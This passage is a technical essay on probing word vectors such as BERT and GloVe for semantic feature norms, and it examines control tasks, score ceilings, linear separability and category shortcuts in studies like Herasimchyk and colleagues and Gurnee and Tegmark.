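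PLS can't copy the input because it reduces the raven's list of properties to 25 numbers, one per component, and predicts all 2,526 properties from them. Those numbers can encode that the list resembles a bird's, so "has feathers" and "has a beak" will rank high, but they can encode little of what distinguishes ravens from other birds. The mapping also can't predict properties that only the raven has.

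BERT's vectors score 0.25, almost as high as the norms themselves. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method limits the result. They argue that with a ceiling this low, one can't tell how much of the score reflects information the vectors share with the norms. Two sets of vectors with very different amounts of information might both score about 0.25.

But the same two numbers can also be read in the vectors' favour. A mapping with 25 components predicts a word's properties almost as well from BERT's vector as from the word's actual list of properties. The vectors therefore seem to provide most of the information that the property lists can provide through 25 components.

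The shuffled properties help to decide between these readings. BERT comes close to the ceiling there too, scoring 0.10 against 0.13, and Herasimchyk and colleagues cite this as further evidence that closeness to the ceiling means little. But if a constant predictor already scores about 0.10, BERT's vectors add nothing on the shuffled properties, while the table itself adds 0.03. On the real properties, the vectors add 0.15 and the table adds 0.17. The two cases look alike only because the raw scores include the constant predictor's score.

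The method limits the score, as Herasimchyk and colleagues say, but most of the score it can reach still comes from the vectors. This result concerns broad patterns such as "bird" or "metal tool". It doesn't show whether the vectors contain finer details, because a mapping with 25 components would lose most of those even if they were in the input.

The ceiling also depends on how the mapping is set up, not just on the norms. Herasimchyk and colleagues chose the number of components to suit BERT's vectors, where extra components soon pick up noise. A self-mapping would probably benefit from more components, since each would add information about the norms being predicted. BERT's scores also rise in some cases with larger mappings. With 300 components, its Buchanan score is 0.21, close to the published ceiling of 0.22. A network with 300 hidden units scores 0.26 on McRae. The study gives no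 ceilings for these larger mappings.

The ceiling is also not a strict upper limit. The norms list a property for the raven only if enough people thought to write it down, so the lists are incomplete. A vector that identified birds more reliably than these lists could in principle score higher than they do.

The ceilings for Binder call for a different explanation. Fully random ratings predict themselves with a correlation of 0.52, and Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that in small datasets "even random numbers expose some learnable structure". But the mapping doesn't need to find any structure. It receives a word's 62 random numbers and has to return them, and with 20 components it can pass on about 20/62 of their variation, or roughly a third. The correlation between a random profile and a copy that keeps this share is about

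$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{62}} = 0.57$$

which is close to the published 0.52. The real ratings reach 0.90 with the same number of components because many of the properties vary together, so 20 directions can capture most of the variation.

### Random categories

Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced the hypernyms, the most important part of the McRae norms, with false ones. They expected this to lower the score considerably, because word vectors are known for grouping things by category, but it fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. *LLMs Explain't* concludes that the mappings are "insensitive to semantic identity".

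The total score couldn't have fallen much, however. An F1 of 0.25 corresponds to 2.9 correct guesses per word, and 0.23 corresponds to 2.7, so the mapping lost about one correct guess for every four words. The raven has three hypernyms among its properties. If the average word has between one and three, they make up between 7% and 22% of its list. The fall of 0.02 is 8% of the original score, or 13% of the 0.15 that seems to depend on the vectors. The loss is therefore roughly in proportion to how much of the table changed. (Because both scores are rounded, the true fall could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03.)

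The change also left most of the information about categories in place. In the altered table, the raven might be listed as a fruit, a building and a musical instrument, but it still has feathers, a beak and wings, and so do the other birds. PLS can use these shared properties to find a direction for birds without the word "bird". Even a mapping that depended entirely on categories would still predict "has feathers" correctly.

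A more informative test would score the hypernym columns separately, before and after the categories are randomized. If the vectors encode the true categories, this score should collapse. If it didn't, that would be real evidence of insensitivity. Neither paper reports these two scores. The average over all properties could hide a complete collapse on the hypernym columns, because the mapping can replace the lost hypernyms in its top ten with other correct properties.

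### The length of a word

The word-length control gives the strongest result, because a table unrelated to meaning scored almost as high as the real one. Each value in that table is the difference in length between a word and a property name, so for "raven", the Binder property "taste" gets 0 and "communication" gets 8. From BERT's vectors, PLS predicts these values with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues report that the two scores don't differ significantly. Their text gives the word-length score as 0.73, but in their table that figure is the self-mapping ceiling. They suspect that the word-length score is high because many property names have the same length and therefore the same rank.

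A constant predictor might seem to explain this result as well. *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (Binder, Conant and colleagues, 2016) uses 65 property names, from three letters long ("low", "sad") to thirteen ("communication", "consequential"). For any word of three letters or fewer, such as "dog", "cup" or "sun", the properties are in the same order, from the shortest name to the longest, so a constant predictor could get all of these words right.

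Most words are longer than that, though, and their rankings differ. Suppose a predictor gives every word the ranking that is correct for six-letter words. Using the 65 names, its rank correlation with the correct ranking is:

| Letters in the word | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

For a typical mix of word lengths, a constant predictor would average around 0.4, which is more than half of 0.71 but leaves a large part of it unexplained.

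The rest probably comes from the vectors, because they appear to contain some information about word length. A constant predictor would have neighbourhood accuracy at chance level. Accuracy for the word-length table is above chance on all three norms: 0.25 against 0.19 on McRae, 0.06 against 0.02 on Buchanan and 0.30 against 0.19 on Binder. The network reaches 0.33 on McRae.

Length is a property of the word, not of the thing it names, and a mapping can learn it. The control therefore shows that a high rank correlation on a dense table needn't have anything to do with meaning, which is reason enough not to accept 0.74 as evidence without further tests. It doesn't show that mappings can predict random information.

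The self-mapping ceiling of 0.73 for this table is harder to explain, because the input contains the exact answers and the mapping recovers 95% of the neighbours by neighbourhood accuracy. Ties between names of equal length can't be the reason, since a method that ranked tied properties arbitrarily could still reach a correlation of at least 0.96 for words of four to eight letters. Something else must be lowering the score, perhaps the way the fitting or the correlation handles so many identical columns. Until the cause is known, the closeness of 0.71 to the real score of 0.74 may be partly a coincidence.

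### Scores from different norms

One of Herasimchyk and colleagues' conclusions holds up whichever explanation of the controls is right. Scores on different norms can't show which kind of knowledge the vectors capture better. By raw score, BERT's vectors look far better at predicting Binder's ratings (0.74) than the McRae properties (0.25). The order changes if the shuffled score counts as the floor and the self-mapping score as the ceiling:

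| Norms | Floor | Real score | Ceiling | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 88% |
| Buchanan | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 75% |
| Binder | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 73% |

McRae now comes first, but these percentages aren't a reliable ranking either. Rounding alone could put the McRae figure anywhere from 82% to 94%. If a constant predictor scores 0.5 on Binder instead of 0.3, the Binder figure drops to 60%. The ceilings also depend on the number of components, which differs between the norms. The raw scores have the same problems, but they are less visible.

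The order can change even when the norms and the scoring stay the same. Using PLS with one averaged BERT vector per word, Chronis and colleagues got an average precision of 0.34 on McRae and 0.29 on Buchanan. When they instead gave each word five vectors, one for each cluster of similar uses in a corpus, and used each vector as a separate training example, they got 0.33 on McRae and 0.37 on Buchanan. Someone comparing the norms would conclude from the first pair of scores that BERT captures the McRae properties better than the Buchanan properties, and from the second pair the opposite.

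Some of the difference between these two norms comes from how researchers processed people's answers. Participants did much the same task in both, because Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell (2019), in *English semantic feature production norms*, took their instructions from the McRae study with small changes. But the McRae norms keep "has four legs" as a single property, while Buchanan and colleagues split it into "four" and "leg". A mapping has to predict one property for the McRae norms and two for the Buchanan norms, and "four" also applies to cars and tables. This choice affects the score even when people's knowledge of dogs and the content of the vectors stay the same.

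The number of participants also affects F1 at 10. Buchanan and colleagues collected 30 valid answers for each of the 1,914 words they added in 2019. For the words from their earlier work, the average was between 60 and 71, depending on where they collected the data. Larger groups tend to mention more different properties, and F1 at 10 depends on the length of a word's property list, so the score depends partly on when the word was added to the database.

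Results can also depend on how later researchers read the file. Buchanan and colleagues list both the original words and their roots. For example, "leave", "leaving" and "left" share the root "leave". If each original form got its own column, that could explain why Herasimchyk and colleagues' matrix has 11,443 columns instead of 3,981. A mapping that correctly predicted "leave" might then get credit several times, or it might fill its top ten with forms of the same word.

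Comparing different vectors on the same norms avoids most of these problems, as long as the method and scoring are also the same. Chronis and colleagues' PLS mappings scored 0.33 on McRae with GloVe vectors and 0.34 with averaged BERT vectors, so the two were about equally good on those properties. On Buchanan, the mappings scored 0.23 with GloVe and 0.29 with BERT, which suggests an advantage for BERT.

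## Why the arrangement of the words can make a property easy to predict

The controls with random properties changed the table Y but not the vectors, which also affect the score. The number of words and dimensions limits which properties a linear mapping can fit, and how the words cluster affects which of those it can predict for new words.

### Almost any labels fit the training words

Suppose someone labels each of the McRae nouns "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. A linear rule fits these labels perfectly if a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, has all the "yes" words on one side and all the "no" words on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of labellings for which such a plane exists. With N words and a rule that has d adjustable weights, it is

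$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

out of $2^N$ possible labellings. The count assumes that the vectors are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a brief proof that adds the words one at a time. If a plane that separates a given labelling of the first N words can pass exactly through the new word, shifting the plane slightly puts that word on either side, so both labels work. If no separating plane can pass through the new word, only one label works. Making a plane pass through a given point removes one free weight, so $C(N,d-1)$ labellings allow both labels. This gives $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$, and applying the rule repeatedly leads to the formula.

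Dividing by $2^N$ gives the share of labellings that a plane can separate, which equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 coin tosses. For the 541 McRae nouns and BERT's 768 dimensions, that means at most 767 heads in 540 tosses, which is certain. For vectors with 300 dimensions and a rule with an intercept, d is 301, and the chance of at most 300 heads in 540 tosses is 99.6%. Ten-fold cross-validation fits a mapping to only about 487 words at a time, and at that size only about one labelling in ten million is not separable. Perfect accuracy on the training words is therefore no evidence that the vectors are related to the property.

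The McRae vectors aren't quite in general position, because the two kinds of hose have the same vector, but a larger dataset changes the result much more. The share of possible labellings that a plane can separate falls to one half when there are twice as many words as weights, which Cover calls the separating capacity. Buchanan's 4,436 words are far beyond that point for BERT's vectors, so a plane can separate almost none of their possible labellings. But most of those labellings assign the property to about half the words, while real properties are usually rare, and rare properties are easier to fit. A plane can separate a single word from all the others unless its vector is a weighted average of theirs (with no negative weights). This should seldom happen in hundreds of dimensions, so a mapping with free weights could probably fit most of the Buchanan properties that belong to just one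 concept.

Cover also asked how often the training labels settle the label of a new point. They leave it open if two planes both fit the training points but put the new point on opposite sides. By Cover's formula, this happens for 99.9% of the separable labellings of 541 words with 300 dimensions and an intercept. A perfect fit to random labels is therefore almost no help in predicting a new word's label. But Cover's calculation explicitly leaves out "bunching according to category", and word vectors do bunch in this way.

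### Strong and weak directions

Which properties carry over to new words depends on the main, or principal, directions of the vectors. Number them from strongest to weakest, and let $v_j$ be the j-th direction and $s_j^2$ the sum of the training words' squared scores along it. Let $u_j$ be the list of those scores, scaled to length 1. Ridge regression then predicts, for a new word x,

$$\hat y(x) = \bar y + \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j^2+\lambda}\,(u_j\cdot y)\,(v_j\cdot x)$$

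where x and y are measured from their training averages. The factor $u_j \cdot y$ measures how closely the property follows direction j among the training words. On those words, the formula keeps the fraction $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)$ of each such part, the same shrinkage as before.

Here is an invented example with four words and two directions:

| Word | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| raven | 3 | 0.5 |
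| crow | 3 | −0.5 |
| spoon | −3 | 0.5 |
| fork | −3 | −0.5 |

The squared scores sum to 36 along direction 1 and to 1 along direction 2. With λ = 4, ridge regression keeps 36/40, or 90%, of whatever follows direction 1, and 1/5, or 20%, of whatever follows direction 2. Three properties that each apply to two of the words fare very differently:

| True of | Follows | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| raven and crow | direction 1 | 90% |
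| raven and spoon | direction 2 | 20% |
| raven and fork | neither | 0% |

Cover's formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16 for four points in a plane. The two exceptions are the last property in the table and its opposite. The second property is separable, so an unrestricted rule would fit it perfectly, but ridge regression barely uses it.

Suppose a new word, "owl", is at (2.8, −0.3). The prediction for the first property ("is a bird") is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.8 = 0.92. The prediction for the second is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44, which is so close to the average of 0.5 that it is barely informative.

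A property that belongs to the raven alone is an equal mixture of the three patterns in the table. Ridge regression keeps most of the first pattern and loses most of the other two, so its predictions mostly separate the birds from the cutlery. It predicts 0.53 for the raven, 0.43 for the crow and close to zero for the spoon and the fork.

These shares also depend on the number of words. With ten times as many words in the same arrangement and the same λ, the sum along direction 2 rises from 1 to 10, and ridge regression keeps 71% of the second property instead of 20%. A low score may therefore mean that there were too few words for the regression to use a weak direction, even if the vectors distinguish the words along it.

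### Why categories lie along strong directions

The numbers in the example were chosen to put the birds far from the cutlery. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why real vectors should have a similar arrangement. They measured the distance between words as the number of steps in the WordNet hierarchy, where "bird" is one step from "animal" and two from "fish". Words closer in the hierarchy appear together in text more often, after correcting for how common each word is, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance.

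From this they proved what the principal directions are in an idealised tree where every category splits in two. The leading direction mostly reflects how general a word is. The strongest directions that separate branches are ordered from broad splits to fine ones. In their example of seven words for organisms, the first of these separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. With the decay rate they fitted to their corpus, the direction for plants and animals has about 1.5 times the variance of the one for birds and fish. Directions that separate large categories also have more variance because more words contribute to it.

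Nava and Wyart then compared the prediction with vectors computed directly from co-occurrence counts, using up to 5,000 small trees for each starting word. The leading directions matched the theory much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The test favours the theory somewhat, because it leaves out ambiguous words and uses only trees with two branches at every step. Even so, the result gives a reason to expect "has feathers", which is true of a whole branch, to be easier to predict than "is green", which cuts across many branches. This could explain some of the gap between taxonomic and perceptual properties in earlier studies, even if writers mention colours as often as categories.

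No single direction accounts for a large share of the variance in an ordinary vocabulary. From a figure that Lenartowicz and Plisiecki report for 40 words with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, one can calculate that the strongest direction accounts for about 6% of the total variance after standardising the coordinates. For random numbers in a table of the same size, the share is about 4.5%. The 40 words came from a general list of rated words, and a set of concrete nouns with many birds and tools might be more strongly clustered.

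### A property invented category by category

Clustering can make even a meaningless property predictable. Suppose 540 words fall into 30 categories of 18, and someone tosses a coin for each word to assign it to drawer A or drawer B. No mapping can predict a new word's drawer better than chance. If the person instead tosses one coin per category, all the words in a category, such as the birds, go into the same drawer. The assignment is just as arbitrary, but a mapping can predict it because words in the same category cluster together.

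A rough calculation shows how easy the prediction is. Suppose every vector has 300 dimensions and length 1, with half of its squared length in a part shared by the whole category and half in a part of its own, and both parts point in random directions. Two words from the same category then have a dot product of about 0.5, and two words from different categories have a dot product typically within 0.06 of zero. The drawers are coded as +1 and −1. The simplest mappings predict the label of a held-out bird from the sign of a sum over the labels of the other 539 words, each weighted by its similarity to that bird. The 17 remaining birds, which share its label, contribute 17 × 0.5 = 8.5 in the right direction. The 522 other words contribute noise with a typical size of about 4, so the sum has the right sign about 98% of the time.

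If a separate coin flip sets each word's label, the 17 birds still dominate the sum, but their labels are unrelated to the held-out bird's label, so accuracy is 50%. Accuracy is also 50% with one coin flip per category if the training words include no birds, because the labels in the other categories don't depend on the flip for birds.

Cover's theorem applies here too, but to the categories rather than the words. With only thirty category centres in 300 dimensions, a plane can separate two classes however the categories are randomly assigned to them. Most new words lie close enough to their own category's centre to fall on the correct side of the plane. A mapping can therefore learn any of the $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible assignments.

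In the second sense of "encode", a simple rule that works for new words, the vectors do encode all billion of these properties. "Is in drawer A" is only an odd name for a particular set of categories, and the vectors identify the categories. A high held-out score for "has a beak" may therefore show only that the vectors distinguish birds from other things, and not that the text contained any information about beaks.

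Controls that randomise each word separately can't detect this. Herasimchyk and colleagues drew their shuffled properties and random hypernyms word by word, so the raven and the crow got unrelated ones and the clusters no longer helped to predict them. When a real property scores higher than such a control, this shows that it follows the arrangement of the words. The drawers would also score higher than the same control, by a similar margin.

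The missing control would give every bird the same false category. It would also test more directly the claim in *LLMs Explain't* that the method "explains geometry, not semantic properties". If mappings predicted such false categories as accurately as real ones, that would support the claim much better than the existing controls do.

### Several properties from one direction

Real properties overlap much more than independent coin tosses would. Suppose a set of 541 nouns contains 40 birds, and a mapping has learned one thing only, a direction that picks out exactly those 40. Using the same rule for four different properties gives the following scores (the counts are invented):

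| Property | Birds that have it | Other words that have it | F1 of the bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a beak | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| has feathers | 40 | 1 (pillow) | 0.99 |
| lays eggs | 40 | 8 (turtle, salmon and others) | 0.91 |
| flies | 34 | 6 (bee, aeroplane and others) | 0.85 |

Someone who read these scores separately might conclude that the vectors contain four pieces of knowledge about birds, when the rule uses only one.

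Fitting a separate regression for each property doesn't remove the problem. With a fixed λ, ridge predictions are a linear function of the property column, so the prediction for "lays eggs" minus the prediction for "has feathers" is exactly what ridge regression would predict for the difference between the two columns. That difference is 0 for 532 of the 541 words, 1 for the eight egg-layers that aren't birds and −1 for the pillow. The mapping can learn to distinguish the two properties only from these nine words, and each test part contains fewer than one of them on average. The eight egg-layers are also spread over several categories, so the difference probably follows directions in which the embeddings vary little, and ridge regression shrinks those the most.

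An average over all test words hides a failure on these nine words. A mapping that gets every bird right and every turtle wrong will still have a good score for "lays eggs".

### Random groups that form the same shapes as categories

Pictures of the vectors can be misleading in a similar way. A language model has a fixed output vector for each token, which it uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied these vectors in Google's Gemma, using 957 concepts from WordNet. They argued that simple categories form simplices, with each category, such as mammals or birds, at one corner. Three categories form a triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and larger numbers form the equivalent shape in more dimensions. They also found that a step from a general concept to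 a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "mammal", is perpendicular to the vector for the general concept.

Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues whitened the vectors by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varied equally in every direction.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same shapes appear even when the words are unrelated or the vectors are random. They ran the original code on five groups of about 100 unrelated words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These groups also formed a simplex, as did the real animal categories when random numbers replaced the model's trained vectors.

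Suppose whitening made all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, with length 1, and let each group's corner be the average of its vectors. The corner of a group of 100 words has a squared length of 1/100, and its dot product with each member is also 1/100. Every member therefore lands exactly on its own group's corner when projected onto the space the corners span, whichever words are in the group. A word in no group lands at the origin.

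Gemma has many more tokens than its vectors have dimensions (2,048), so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. For random groups of 100 words, members score about 1 on the axis of their own corner and other words score about 0, both typically within 0.22, so the groups still look well separated. This is the training-set problem again, because the plot shows the same words that determined where the corners are.

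The perpendicular steps can arise in the same way. Let G be a large group, H a smaller group inside it, and $m_G$ and $m_H$ their averages. With perpendicular vectors of length 1, both $m_H \cdot m_G$ and $m_G \cdot m_G$ equal one divided by the number of words in G. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$m_G \cdot (m_H - m_G) = 0$$

so the step from G to H is perpendicular to $m_G$, even if G and H are random lists.

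Park, the original paper's first author, agreed in a reply that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described several new ones. With shuffled vectors, a group and its subgroup still gave perpendicular steps, as the calculation above predicts. But when Park and colleagues split the words used to estimate the vectors, so that the subgroup was no longer simply contained in the larger group's data, only the real vectors kept the pattern. Park also rejected another of the critics' examples, in which "joy" and "sadness" had seemed perpendicular, because the plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine between the two was 0.22.

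The split is a good answer for the perpendicular steps, because real groups pass the new test and random ones fail. Park's answer about the simplices is weaker. Park says that the contribution was to define concept vectors with a length as well as a direction, that the shapes follow from this definition, and that real tokens are slightly scattered around the corners. This doesn't explain how a simplex of animals differs from one of toasters and penguins. Plotting words that weren't used to estimate the corners would help, since new birds should land near the bird corner, but there is no reason to expect new words to land near the corner of a random group.

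We may not learn much about how the model works even from the perpendicular steps. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same pattern in vectors they built from their fitted co-occurrence curve, without a language model. They conclude that the pattern needn't come from a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. However, their estimates for a concept and its parent used overlapping sets of words, so containment alone could explain part of their result.

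### How many properties a vector can hold

If one direction can serve for several properties, one possible reason is that there isn't room for more directions. McRae's 2,526 properties can't all have perpendicular directions in BERT's 768 dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many properties can fit if their directions only have to be nearly perpendicular.

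They assume that a vector is the sum of the directions $a_i$ of the properties that are present, with at most k of the m properties present at once. A linear readout $b_i$ then gives

$$b_i \cdot x = \sum_{j} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the value of property j. The readout is accurate if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and the other terms, the interference, add up to little. For an error below ε, it's enough for every other dot product to be below ε/k, since at most k of them count at once. Random directions achieve this with high probability when d is of the order of $k^2 \log m$. Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions and readouts can do much better: d must be at least of the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. A nonlinear readout needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions.

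Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of properties can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a fixed k, doubling d roughly squares the number of properties the construction can hold. The lower bound also applies to yes-or-no properties that each have their own threshold, which is the usual setting for feature norms.

The guarantee is too cautious to be useful at the size of the McRae norms. With 13 properties per word, the random construction in the proof would need about 21,000 dimensions to keep every error below one half, while giving each property its own dimension would take only 2,526. But the proof covers the worst combination of properties. For a typical combination, the interference from 13 random directions in 768 dimensions is about $\sqrt{13/768} = 0.13$, well below a threshold of one half. Such vectors would give about one false reading for every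 six or seven words, across all 2,526 properties. A shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't explain why mappings from BERT predict so few McRae properties correctly. This calculation doesn't show whether BERT's training produces such an arrangement. Garg and colleagues don't test word vectors.

A mapping can easily confuse the readout $b_i$ with the property's own direction $a_i$, but their analysis also shows that the two don't have to point the same way. The readout has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other properties, and in some of their constructions $a_i$ and $b_i$ are almost perpendicular. They have to be closely aligned only if both have lengths close to 1. The weights that a regression finds for "has a smell" may therefore predict smell well without pointing in the direction a word's vector would move if the thing it names began to smell.

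Finally, the bounds require the readout to work for every combination of up to k properties, including a beak without feathers. A held-out score measures performance only on the combinations that occur in the norms. If everything with a beak in the norms also has feathers, a mapping can use one direction for both properties without lowering its score, even if the vectors have ample room for two.

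## Category, frequency and spelling as shortcuts

A mapping that detects only birds will score well on "has a beak", "lays eggs" and "flies", and would score just as well on an arbitrary property whose values were assigned by category. "Is a bird" is then a shortcut feature, meaning other information in the vectors that predicts the property in this dataset. Testing the mapping on words where the shortcut and the property disagree reveals the shortcut, because accuracy drops sharply on those words. For example, a mapping for "flies" that relies on the bird category will accept "penguin" and reject "bee".

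Ordinary held-out testing seldom exposes this, because such words are rare. In the earlier example of 541 nouns, 34 of the 40 birds could fly, and so could six other things. Predicting that all birds fly and nothing else does is correct for 529 words and wrong for 12. Overall accuracy is 98%, but accuracy on the 12 words that separate the two explanations is zero. Some researchers have therefore built tests from words like these 12, and others have held out whole groups so that recognising the group doesn't help.

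### Negative examples that resemble the positive ones

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, started from the CSLB norms. Because the norms leave out many true properties, they first had to find words that definitely lack a property. They began with logical exclusion, reasoning for example that food almost certainly has no wheels. But the words without wheels were then all food, animals and plants, so a classifier could succeed by recognising vehicles. They therefore also asked crowd workers about words with vectors close to those of the positive examples. For wheels, they looked at the neighbours of "car", "sledge" and "ship".

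They fitted logistic regressions and small neural networks to Google's word2vec vectors, with leave-one-out testing. For comparison, they averaged the vectors of the positive training words and classified the words closest to that average as positive. They took it as a sign that the vectors carry the property itself if the classifiers succeeded where this similarity method failed.

The table gives some of their F1 scores. "Crowd" marks the sets built only from crowd judgements. The last column is the F1 score from labelling every word as having the property, which is 2p/(2p + n) for p words with it and n without it.

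| Property | With / without | Similarity | Logistic regression | Accept every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| is dangerous (crowd) | 131 / 84 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| found in seas (crowd) | 47 / 28 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
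| is black | 42 / 89 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| is red | 29 / 80 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens concluded, with many reservations, that the vectors carry properties that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous, but not colours. They suspected that the two visual properties that scored well, being made of wood and being black, did so through a category shortcut. Many of the things not made of wood were animals and food, and many of the black things were animals.

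The classifier for "dangerous" scores 0.37 higher than the one for "red", but accepting every word (last column) alone produces a gap of 0.35, because a larger share of the words in the "dangerous" set have the property. The comparison with the similarity method is also less informative than it seems, because that method ignores the negative examples and can only accept words near a single average. On "dangerous" and "used in cooking", it does worse than accepting everything. A classifier can beat it by combining several categories, such as weapons, predators and drugs, without finding anything that dangerous things have in common.

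The crowd-only sets provide better evidence. With closely related negative examples, the logistic regression's F1 fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the three properties with enough data. The classifiers also got some close comparisons right. They classified "rhinoceros" as dangerous but not "giraffe" or "zebra", and they classified "sled" and "skidoo" as not having wheels. Sommerauer and Fokkens don't report how often the classifiers got such comparisons right.

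Performance did collapse in one of their experiments. They trained classifiers on words that were clearly either animals or food, then tested them on a set that included words for both, such as "chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey". The animal classifier scored 0.88 and the food classifier 0.36, where accepting every word would have scored 0.79. The classifiers had assigned each word to its more common sense. In the training words, being an animal went with not being food, so the contrast between the two categories was enough to separate them, but it isn't enough to classify words that belong to both.

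In *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, Sommerauer (2022) developed the approach with larger sets for 21 properties. The aim, described in *Towards interpretable, data-derived distributional meaning representations for reasoning* (Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen, 2019), was to include examples that general similarity can't separate, such as the seagull and the penguin for "flies". Sommerauer checked each set for features that might mislead a classifier and found some in all but six. "Lays eggs" and "used in cooking" raised the most concern, because their positive and negative examples were easy to separate and also differed in word frequency. "Used in cooking" had the near-perfect score in 2018.

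In the new experiments, the vectors again appeared to lack information about colour. They seemed to reflect that a lemon is a citrus fruit, but not that it is yellow. Classifiers for other properties scored higher than on a control task, but their errors suggested that they had learned fine-grained categories instead.

### Words that are typical category names

A similar shortcut affects research on relations between words. To detect whether the second word in a pair names a category that includes the first, as in (dog, animal), researchers joined the two vectors end to end and trained a classifier on labelled pairs. In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues reported that such classifiers mostly learn whether the second word is a typical category name, rather than how the two words are related. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) explains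 that if the training pairs include (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled as correct, a classifier may accept any new pair that ends in "animal".

For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows that this is unavoidable. Its score for a pair of words x and y is

$$s(x,y) = a\cdot x + b\cdot y + c$$

and it accepts the pair if the score is positive. No term depends on both words together, so exchanging the second words of two pairs leaves the total unchanged:

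$$s(\text{dog},\text{animal}) + s(\text{rifle},\text{weapon}) = s(\text{dog},\text{weapon}) + s(\text{rifle},\text{animal})$$

If the classifier accepts both pairs on the left, the total is positive, so it must also accept at least one of the false pairs on the right. Using the difference between the two vectors as input doesn't help, because the score is still a sum of one term for each word.

Real classifiers do worse than this minimum. On BLESS, a standard set of word pairs, the best classifier had an average precision of 0.995 over its top 100 pairs when the false pairs were random. Researchers then added 139 false pairs made by switching the categories of true pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). The classifier accepted 121 of them, and its average precision fell to 0.575.

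Levy and colleagues proposed a lexical split, in which no word appears in both the training and the test pairs. This prevents a classifier from memorising "animal", but researchers have to discard every pair whose words fall into different sets. Even then, a classifier could learn the region of the vector space where category names lie. On *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of graded judgements about whether one thing is a type of another, regressions gave high scores even to clear negatives such as (plant, animal). With a lexical split, almost all the ordinary least-squares models and many ridge models did no better than methods with no training on the task.

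### Countries and centuries

The most detailed study of a group shortcut concerns geography and history. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) showed that linear mappings from the activations of Llama-2 models could predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures. Many readers took this as evidence of an internal map and timeline. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the same predictions from static vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. On Gurnee and Tegmark's data and split, GloVe, word2vec and fastText reached an R² of 0.42 to 0.59.

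An R² for data that fall into groups has two sources. The total variation of the true values splits exactly into variation between groups and variation within them:

$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 = \sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2 + \sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\bar y_g)^2$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of items in group g and $\bar y_g$ is their average. If the first term on the right makes up 96% of the total, someone who knows only each item's group can reach an R² of 0.96 by predicting the group average. Predicting the differences within groups perfectly would add only the remaining 0.04.

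Barenholtz calculated this score for countries and centuries and measured how well each mapping ordered items within groups. The within-group columns in the table show correlations after subtracting the group averages. Pythia is another open language model. For both models, the activations come from a layer chosen on validation data.

| Input | R², latitude / longitude | Within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Within centuries |
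|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 / 0.97 | – | 1.00 | – |

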